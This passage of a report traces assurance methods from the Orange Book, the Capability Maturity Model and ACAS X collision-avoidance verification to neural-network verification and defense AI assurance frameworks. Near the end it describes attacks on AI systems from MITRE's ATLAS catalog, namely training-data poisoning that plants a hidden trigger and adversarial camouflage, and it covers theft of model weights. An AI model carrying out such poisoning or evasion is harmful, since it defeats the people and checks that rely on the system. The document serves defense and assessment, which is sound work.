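Manufacturers soon found it hard to predict which class a product would receive. A draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. According to Lipner, discussions at the time centered on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no remnants of deleted ones. Evaluators and manufacturers debated the meaning of the criteria in an online forum that accumulated more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents even for C2 and B1. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their programmers did not necessarily use.

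Evaluation for A1, the highest rating, could take years. Developers began work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defense network. It received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of detailed evaluation. Digital Equipment began planning an A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and did not begin full field tests until late 1989. By then, customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations. The company canceled the product in 1990 because it expected too few sales. Lipner was the manager responsible for the decision.

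The original version of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 product, sold fewer than 30 copies. Agencies asked for strong security in their requests for bids and then often waived the requirement. Export controls also limited sales abroad. With few buyers, each copy was expensive, and after years in evaluation a product was out of date when it reached the market. Both problems reduced demand further.

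The authors had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work up to higher ratings. But in 1987 the government adopted a policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92," that required C2 products for national security information. Most large manufacturers then had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and features such as individual log-ins and audit records became common. Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have become common without the policy.

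### Why the Common Criteria replaced it

The Orange Book process was open only to American companies, so other countries set up their own. A manufacturer that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic might have to pay for two evaluations. Each Orange Book class also required both a set of security features and a level of evidence, so a simple device with few features could not earn a high class no matter how thoroughly it was proved correct. European governments graded features and evidence separately. The international Common Criteria, signed in 1999, largely followed the European approach and let many countries accept one another's results.

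The change did not settle whether evaluation made products safer. Lipner writes that independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, and that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. This is strong evidence that the lower classes did not make products safer, since about 80 percent of Orange Book evaluations were at B1 or below. The evidence about A1 is much weaker because few people used A1 products. In 2014, the American branch of the Common Criteria decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited them to narrow tests of specific features.

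Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it drew researchers and companies into work that customers did not want. He had a stake in the matter, having canceled one of the most ambitious products built to meet the standard, but the sales figures support his claim about customer demand. They do not show that the high classes failed to provide security.

### The Capability Maturity Model

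The Orange Book was best suited to operating systems that many customers would buy. But contractors write most weapon software for a single defense program, and officials choose the contractor before the software exists, so they cannot evaluate the product but can examine how the company works.

In 1986, the government asked the SEI for a way to assess software contractors. Watts Humphrey, who had recently come from IBM, led the work, with help from MITRE. He and his colleagues drew on manufacturing, especially the quality expert Philip Crosby's five-stage "maturity grid" and the principle that a stable, measured process yields better products. Much of the idea came from industry, as it had with fault trees, and the SEI turned it into a detailed public standard and trained people to apply it. *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out the mature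 version.

| Level | Name | How the organization works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Few stable procedures; success depends on individual effort |
| 2 | Repeatable | Each project plans and tracks its cost, schedule and requirements, and controls changes |
| 3 | Defined | All projects use versions of one documented process, with training and peer review |
| 4 | Managed | Staff measure the process and the quality of the software, and keep both within set limits |
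| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use those measurements to prevent defects and test new methods |

Each level above level 1 has its own "key process areas," for a total of 18 across the levels. To reach a level, an organization must satisfy every area at that level and below. A company with brilliant programmers and thorough testing stays at level 1 if it has no system for controlling changes to its code.

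A trained team assigns a level after reading documents and interviewing staff from a sample of projects. Some companies commissioned these appraisals to improve their own work. Government teams also evaluated bidders before awarding contracts. In 1999, the Defense Department made level 3 or its equivalent the goal for contractors writing software for its largest programs. A company below that level needed a plan for reducing the risk. In 2000, the SEI introduced a broader successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, which the professional association ISACA now owns.

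### Evidence on defects and schedules

Most studies found that organizations did better as they moved up the levels. In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994) collected results for the SEI from 13 organizations using the model. The median yearly reduction was 39 percent for defects reported by customers and 19 percent for the time needed to bring out a product. But only five organizations supplied usable figures on defects, with reductions ranging from 10 to 94 percent, and only two supplied figures on time. The SEI had sought out organizations with data to share, which probably favored successful ones.

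*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compares 34 projects in one Motorola division. Projects at level 2 had 890 defects per million lines of code, adjusted for programming language. The figure fell to 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5, a sevenfold improvement overall. Productivity rose less steadily, with level 3 projects about 20 percent less productive than those at level 2. Comparing projects within one company removes many differences between companies, but the projects may still have differed in difficulty or in the skill of their staff.

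In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) tried to account for some of those differences by using statistical models that allowed for factors such as a product's size and complexity. They studied 30 products that one large company had developed over 12 years. A 1 percent increase in process maturity went with about a 1.6 percent increase in quality, measured as the amount of code per defect. The extra procedures took effort, but having fewer defects to correct saved more, so projects with more mature processes finished sooner and took less work.

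The evidence from many organizations about meeting schedules is weaker because it rests on opinion. In *A Systematic Survey of CMM Experience and Results*, Herbsleb and Goldenson (1996) surveyed people whose organizations had been through an appraisal. About 40 percent of those at level 1 rated their organization good or excellent at meeting schedules, compared with about 80 percent at level 3. People who had worked hard to reach level 3 had reason to rate the results favorably.

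None of these studies assigned organizations to levels at random. A well-run company may find it easier both to reach a high level and to write good software, in which case the level is partly a sign of quality rather than a cause of it. That possibility matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to adopt the model, but less to a buyer, who only needs the level to predict quality.

### Learning to pass the appraisal

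For a buyer, the greater danger is that a maturity level will stop being a reliable sign of quality once contracts depend on it. James Bach, a software tester, warned in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994) that companies would pursue the level instead of the quality it was supposed to represent. He also pointed out that the model had little place for talented individuals, and that some of the most successful commercial software companies would have been rated at level 1 for the way they worked.

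Ten years later, in *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004), the journalist Christopher Koch described the market for ratings. Companies advertised ratings that only a small part of the business had earned, and buyers seldom asked which part. Companies also paid for their own appraisals and helped choose the projects the appraisers would see.

Coaching can make a rating much less reliable for buyers, even if the appraisal stays the same. Suppose 30 of 100 contractors really work at level 3, and all of them pass the appraisal. If 10 percent of the other 70 also pass, there are 37 level 3 ratings, and 81 percent are genuine. If half of the 70 learn to pass, there are 65 ratings, and only 46 percent are genuine.

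The Orange Book was less vulnerable to this problem because government evaluators examined the product and made the final decision. But the evaluators still had to rely on documents that companies sometimes wrote only to satisfy them.

### What a buyer can infer about a particular program

An Orange Book class applied to one version of one product in a stated configuration. A buyer of a B2 system could infer that evaluators had examined it and found that it enforced the rules on reading and writing, but not that it would stay available or calculate correctly, because the classes were mainly about keeping data secret. The rating also did not necessarily cover the way the buyer would use the product. In 1996, Windows NT held a C2 rating only for computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. Under the Department of Defense standard, a product rating was not approval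 for any particular use. An official still had to examine the whole installation and accept the risk.

A maturity level is weaker evidence about any one program. If the Motorola figures hold elsewhere, a buyer can expect fewer defects, on average, from a level 5 organization than from a level 2 organization. But a contractor may assign its best people to the projects that appraisers see and a new team to the buyer's. Projects also vary at level 5. In *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, Agrawal and Chari (2007) studied 37 projects at four level 5 organizations. Their statistical models' predictions were off by an average of about 12 percent for effort and schedule, and about 49 percent for defects.

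A defect count is also a poor guide to safety, because most defects are harmless, yet a single wrong constant stranded the Milstar satellite. A maturity level is useful evidence for a buyer who is choosing a contractor and worried about cost and delay. But if the buyer needs to know that a program will never do a particular thing, only evidence about that program will help. The Orange Book's highest classes came closer to providing such evidence.

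Like the maturity model, ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly, applies to an organization's policies and procedures, though its certificate has no levels. *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) sets requirements for the organizations that certify companies under this standard. A customer cannot infer from the certificate how a particular AI model will behave.

The safety frameworks of AI companies are closer to the Orange Book, because they call for tests of individual models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But these levels measure how dangerous a model could be, whereas the Orange Book's classes measured how well a product was protected.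 To judge a model's protection, a buyer would need the separate evidence about its safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's own staff review that evidence and its leaders decide whether it is sufficient.

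## Verifying computed decisions in aircraft collision avoidance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a warning system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with several other organizations, including APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory. A computer worked out the system's advice by optimization, producing a table of numbers that nobody could read through. The Orange Book's evaluators could ask a programmer about a rule they did not understand, but the ACAS X table had no human author to ask. Its developers had to show that the table was safe to use in an airliner.

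### From written rules to a computed table

Large airliners already carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which Lincoln Laboratory had helped design after a series of midair collisions. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and advises whichever would keep them farther apart. Engineers added many special rules to allow for sensor errors and differences between pilots.

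*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) estimated that jet airliners had only one midair collision every 100 million flight hours. But in 2002, two aircraft equipped with the system (TCAS) collided over Überlingen, Germany. One pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had advised a climb. The other aircraft was also descending on TCAS's advice, which the system did not reverse. TCAS also alerted too often. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported that in some situations, more than 80 percent of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

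Lincoln's engineers replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework from the 1950s for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) is an early account written for the FAA. A *state* describes where the two aircraft are and how fast they are moving, and a realistic model may need 10 million states. An *action* is to issue one of the possible advisories or none. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action, taking into account that the pilot may respond late. *Costs* are large for a near midair collision and small for an alert, with additional costs for reversing or strengthening earlier advice.

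The computer then finds the lowest-cost action in every state by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment the aircraft would meet, where the costs are known, and works backward one step at a time. An encounter can unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe, but the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state from its sensors once a second and looks up the advice for that state.

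### A small encounter

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will pass each other in 20 seconds, and only one of them has the system. The model works in 10-second steps and divides altitude into levels 250 feet apart, the distance an aircraft climbs in one step at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft collide if they are on the same level when they pass.

Without an alert, the equipped aircraft stays on its level with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.2 each. After a "climb" alert, it rises one level with probability 0.9 and stays on its level with probability 0.1 because the pilot does not respond in time. A "descend" alert works the same way in the other direction. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 100 for each 10 seconds of alerting.

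The calculation starts 10 seconds before the aircraft pass. If they are on the same level, silence costs 0.6 × 1,000 = 600, and an alert costs 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 200. If they are one level apart, silence costs 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, and an alert that moves them farther apart costs 100. If they are two levels apart, silence costs nothing. The computer keeps the lowest cost for each state and uses it to calculate the costs at 20 seconds:

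- Silence: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160
- Climb: 100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 210

The table entry is therefore "no alert," and the system alerts 10 seconds later, although no engineer wrote a rule about waiting. Kochenderfer and colleagues published a simplified version of ACAS X that has a similar delay when aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

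Engineers still make the value judgments, because they choose the costs. With no system, these two aircraft would collide 44 percent of the time. Waiting and then alerting reduces that to 6 percent, while alerting at both steps would reduce it to 1 percent. With the cost of an alert set at 100, the table advises waiting, which saves one alert at the higher risk. If an alert cost 20, alerting at both steps would have a total cost of 50 and waiting 80, so the table would advise an immediate climb. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss the choice of costs, which is the most important decision in the design.

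### Testing in simulated airspace

Flight tests alone could not have established the system's safety. By the rule used for missile firings, showing that the collision rate was below one per 100 million hours would take about 300 million flight hours without a collision. Lincoln Laboratory instead used radar data to build encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft move when they come near each other. Engineers can generate as many realistic encounters as they need from such a model and simulate each one with and without the system.

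The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near midair collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a collision is counted as the event to avoid, the risk ratio in the small encounter above is 0.06/0.44, or about 0.14.

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions without any system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. ACAS X also alerted 40 percent less often overall, and 56 percent less often when aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, as their pilots intended.

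ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, issuing 2,783 more alerts, an increase of more than a third. The engineers had left these approaches out of the optimization model because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake, so the optimization did not account for needless alerts there.

The team also replayed the paths of more than 100,000 real encounters recorded by radar, and tested the logic on unusually difficult ones. After each round of tests, experts reviewed the results and asked for changes. The recordings helped check the models against what real aircraft had done. But TCAS had issued an alert in every one of them, so they could not show where ACAS X would issue needless alerts that TCAS would not. Developers have since run billions of hours of virtual test flights, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing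 center. More simulated hours make the risk ratio more precise, but they do not correct a mistake in the encounter model.

The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, with the new logic running on existing TCAS hardware in preplanned encounters. A test like this can show that the logic works on real equipment and that pilots find the alerts acceptable, but it involves far too few encounters to measure a risk ratio. RTCA, which writes technical standards for aviation, published a standard for the airliner version in 2018 and one for large unmanned aircraft in 2020.

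### Comparing the table with a proof

Even billions of hours of simulation don't test every possible encounter. With FAA funding, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked with APL engineers to prove when the system's advice was safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived a "safe region" for each advisory. If the other aircraft starts inside the region and the pilot follows the advice, no near midair collision can occur.

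For example, suppose two aircraft fly level toward each other at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds at once with an upward acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft reaches its climb rate, its gain in height after *t* seconds is about

25*t* − 25²/(2 × 8) = 25*t* − 39 feet.

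The pilot's aircraft must gain more than 100 feet of altitude, which takes about 5.6 seconds, before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet. The advice is safe if the other aircraft starts more than about 5,000 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the starting distance must be 4,000 feet greater.

The team wrote general formulas for these regions and checked them with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved that, under their assumptions, no near midair collision occurs if every advisory satisfies its formula. The formulas do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes.

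*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) then compared the formulas with the table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, the two disagreed at about 15 billion points, or 2.3 percent of the total. At each of these, the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7 percent included points where no advice could be proved safe, such as those where the aircraft were already too close to avoid each other. The percentages are also a poor guide to the risk on a typical flight, since aircraft reach some points far more often than others.

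One disagreement revealed a design problem. An aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above and 4,000 feet away, descended at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have passed each other's altitude well before meeting. The table's advice was "do not climb," which made the first aircraft level off in the other's path. About 20 seconds later, they were less than 70 feet apart vertically. The team traced the advice largely to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving that part of the system. In another case, the table gave no advice when two aircraft were about seven seconds from meeting.

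Many of the other disagreements may have been false alarms. The proof assumed that a pilot would follow the same advice forever, while ACAS X can reverse or strengthen its advice a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to later advisories.

The comparison could also have missed dangers. It assumed perfect sensors, straight flight and another aircraft with no avoidance system of its own. It covered only the grid points. Between them, ACAS X blends the neighboring values, which can produce advice that is not the best choice at any of those neighbors. Finding the timing error is stronger evidence of the method's value than the overall percentage.

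### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, advises either a turn or "clear of conflict," which means no turn is needed. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs, such as distance and speed, and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

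The networks accept any input values within their ranges, so engineers could not check them point by point, as Jeannin's team had checked the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used the networks' structure instead. Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For example, suppose a network with two such units outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and engineers need to know that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. If *x* is zero or positive, the second unit is inactive and the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, the first unit is inactive and the output is −*x*. Neither can exceed 1 in this range, so checking two cases is enough to cover infinitely many inputs.

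With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. Splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
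| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| The same, if it is close ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left," the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
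| Four other properties, each for a particular situation | 1 each | All proved |

The team judged the 35 failures of the second property acceptable because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice. The property was stricter than necessary in those cases. The other failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

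### What a proof about a network covers

The third property in the table applies only when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and nearly head-on, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At those speeds, they would meet in less than a second. The proof guarantees that the network will advise a turn, but a turn of at most 3 degrees per second could do little in that time.

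The proof also covers only the numbers the network receives. If a faulty sensor places the other aircraft 2,500 feet away when it is really 1,700 feet away, the network's input falls outside the property, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover how the aircraft moves after the advice. To show that the aircraft avoids a collision, engineers would need a separate proof about its motion, with assumptions like those of Jeannin's team. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of proof. In a later presentation, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues still listed the combined effect of many successive decisions among the main difficulties.

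Retraining a network changes it, so engineers have to prove each property again. The original proofs also had a small gap, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Its developers limited the rounding error but could not guarantee that it never affected an answer.

### How far verification reaches now

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verification programs. Some of the original checks took days, but a 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. A program that researchers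 built in two months with an AI coding tool came second, with 3,108.

The best programs mostly calculate the range of values that each layer of a network can produce. In the two-unit example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that the sum is at most 2. The program has to split the input range at zero to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. For large networks, this splitting can take too long. Leading programs therefore usually use methods that should never approve a false claim but may fail to prove a true one, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

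Verification programs can have bugs too. One entry in the 2026 competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and another gave 955. The organizers eventually want programs to produce proofs that others can check, which would make the results better evidence for assurance.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has slightly fewer, at 124 million. Size is therefore not the only obstacle to verifying language models. They also use the transformer, an architecture that is harder to analyze. The two image-classifying transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

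Researchers have obtained only narrow results for GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's predicted next token, a word or part of a word, would stay the same after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. A looser safety margin raised the figure to 54 percent but allowed some false certificates, so the choice of margin depended on testing. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof about closing quotation marks, but it applies to a specially constructed component, not to GPT-2's own mechanism. The property also failed on an input outside the proof's stated range.

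Proving a claim about every possible input is much harder. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a program that can only observe a model's outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every input. Researchers can avoid this only by restricting the inputs to a set with a simple mathematical description.

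They also need an exact statement of what the model must do. The FAA's engineers could define a near midair collision with two distances, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that people who could define correct behavior precisely would often not need a neural network.

One of the competition's tests avoids this problem by checking a much smaller network. Another model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The verification program can prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout a particular range of those numbers, but not that every way of asking the question falls within that range.

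## How defense research centers assess AI systems

Proofs about neural networks still cover only fairly small networks and precisely stated properties, so defense research centers mostly assess AI by publishing methods for examining systems and norms for developers to meet, and by testing particular models. A sensible method or norm may not have made any system safer, so it matters whether anyone has used it on a system in service.

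Suppose an intelligence agency wants a neural network to sort satellite pictures. The network sends any picture that seems to show a mobile missile launcher to an analyst and files the rest. Its worst error is to file a picture with a launcher in it, because it could be months before anyone looks at that picture.

### MITRE's four steps

MITRE treats AI assurance as a process for finding and managing risk throughout a system's life. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, divide the process into four steps:

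1. **Discover needs.** The team works out what the system is for, who will use or misuse it, and what could go wrong. Analysts might need to know why the network filed a picture, for example.
2. **Characterize risks.** The team estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, mostly in words, and ranks the risks. A missed launcher would rank above a false alarm that wastes a minute of an analyst's time.
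3. **Evaluate risks.** Testers examine the parts, then the whole system, then the system with its users in realistic conditions.
4. **Manage risks.** The team changes the design, restricts its use or documents the risk that remains. The agency might decide that analysts will sort all cloudy pictures themselves.

The team records the results in an assurance plan, which stays with the system. The plan describes the system and its risks, names the people responsible for each task, and sets rules for monitoring, making changes and handling incidents.

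Most of MITRE's process would be familiar to an engineer who has used MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard, but it gives more attention to discovering risks, because those of AI are less well understood than those of ordinary machinery. It also covers poor performance that harms nobody. To help with the first step, *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 50 documents and sorts 66 assurance needs into 11 categories, such as "safe" and "interpretable." The list can remind a team of needs it has overlooked, but it does not show which matter most for a particular system.

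MITRE tried the process in five quick pilot studies. The one that Robbins and colleagues describe in detail involved a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient's room and measures vital signs with a camera. The team worried most that the robot would record the results under the wrong patient's name or get lost. It redesigned the software so that a patient mix-up would require several unlikely, independent failures, and added a separate positioning system to check the robot's location. A second round of analysis identified 58 risks. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with people, the team judged these risks adequately controlled.

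The pilot led to design changes, but only in a prototype, so it is not evidence that the process has improved a fielded system. Robbins and colleagues give no failure rates, and the protection against mix-ups depends on failures being independent, an assumption that has often been wrong in other systems. The team also wrote procedures for monitoring the robot and controlling changes to it, but did not put them into practice.

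MITRE staff have also written a checklist for the Defense Department's testers. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes scoring developers' choices and using the checklist answers to plan tests. If the developers have defined the hardware's limits, for instance, testers should test up to those limits. If not, they should test the hardware until it fails.

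Like the Capability Maturity Model, the checklist is partly a way to judge a product by how it was made. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations in pilots.

### Assurance cases and the 2025 framework

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the Defense Department that centers on assurance cases. Five of the seven authors worked in the department's AI office, one at MITRE and one at APL. The framework builds on MITRE's process and adds the approvals that military systems need.

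Every system has the same top claim: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Engineers break this into subclaims and collect evidence for each. For the picture sorter, the scope might be daytime pictures of one region from one type of satellite. Part of its assurance case could look like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
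|---|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 1 in 100 launchers | It found the launcher in all 300 test pictures | All the pictures date from summer |
| An enemy cannot easily hide a launcher from it | Testers tried 20 camouflage patterns, and none worked | An enemy may find a pattern that does |
| Analysts use its results properly | Twelve analysts did so in a two-week trial | Analysts may check less carefully after months without an error |
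| The agency will notice if it gets worse | Someone checks a random sample of filed pictures each day | The sample may reveal a problem too slowly |

Under the rule used for missile firings, the 300 successes support the first subclaim, but only for pictures like those in the test. Suppose that in winter a fifth of the launchers stand in snow, and the network misses 15 percent of those. Even if it misses only 1 percent of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 1, or 3.8 percent. The engineers can test the network on snowy pictures or narrow the scope to exclude snow.

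The framework has three phases. Developers first write the claims and agree with the stakeholders on what evidence is needed and who will review it. They then test the system, fix problems and test again until the stakeholders accept the top claim. Once the system is in use, its operators monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

Monitoring can be slow to reveal errors. Suppose the network sorts 10,000 pictures a day, 100 of them show launchers, and it misses one. Someone who checks 500 of the roughly 9,900 pictures filed as having no launcher has about a 5 percent chance of finding the miss each day, or about one find every 20 days. If the network missed ten times as many launchers, the checks would find one about every two days.

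A single argument can expose gaps between specialists' checks. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks only its mechanical parts. Both might approve the robot without anyone testing whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

But the framework leaves the most difficult decisions to its users, who must set an acceptable level of risk, choose the test methods and assign responsibilities. It defines a system as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. They must be able to see the evidence, but they could still accept a persuasive argument that is wrong. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework and acknowledge that practical use will require more detail.

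Assurance cases have failed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, should have revealed the fire hazard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

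### Building confidence by eliminating doubts

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. At the SEI, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed an approach that directs attention to reasons for doubt. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), they propose that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers identify reasons it might be wrong and eliminate them. They look for three kinds of doubt, which might apply to the picture sorter as follows:

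- **The claim may be false.** The network might miss launchers under netting, so the engineers test it on pictures of launchers under nets.
- **The evidence may be faulty.** The people who labeled the test pictures might have overlooked some launchers themselves, so a second team labels the pictures again.
- **The claim may not follow from the evidence.** Good results in summer might not hold in winter, so the engineers add winter pictures.

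If the engineers have identified 12 doubts and eliminated nine, they report "nine out of 12." This does not mean the claim has a 75 percent chance of being true. One of the three remaining doubts could matter more than the other 11 together, and a team could improve its score by listing doubts that are easy to eliminate.

The method also cannot count doubts nobody has thought of, the same problem Leveson raised about fault trees. Still, a list of open doubts gives the official who accepts the risk more to question than a list of successful tests. The SEI's report explains the method with examples but does not measure whether systems assessed this way fail less often.

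### MITRE's catalog of attacks

An assurance case for the picture sorter also has to cover deliberate attacks. MITRE's public catalog ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) lists techniques attackers use against AI and measures that can block them. An enemy might slip mislabeled pictures into the training data so that the network learns to ignore launchers with a certain marking, or paint a launcher with a pattern that confuses the network.

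A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can use MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attack techniques to plan its work. MITRE also offers Arsenal, a software tool that helps red teams carry out some of these techniques. Companies and agencies can share anonymized reports of real incidents through the ATLAS community to warn others.

Robbins and colleagues report that more than 100 companies and government organizations have helped shape the defenses recommended in ATLAS, which shows that people find it useful. They give no figures on whether its users suffer fewer successful attacks. A catalog is also most useful against known techniques, and a capable enemy may have others.

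### RAND's security levels

Another danger is theft of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. An enemy with the picture sorter's weights could privately test camouflage until the sorter missed a launcher.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed such thefts in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. They then defined five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

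| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organizations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations, when the theft is a top priority |

For each level, the report also recommends a set of protective measures that RAND expects to be roughly enough to achieve it. RAND later extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model. These insights are harder to guard because, as RAND points out, they also exist in people's heads and can leak through conversation.

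RAND's levels are now commonly used to describe AI security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, with policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. According to AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, DeepMind's policy recommends security roughly equivalent to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. The policy would recommend about SL4 once AI could do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations, with no details or means of holding the company to them.

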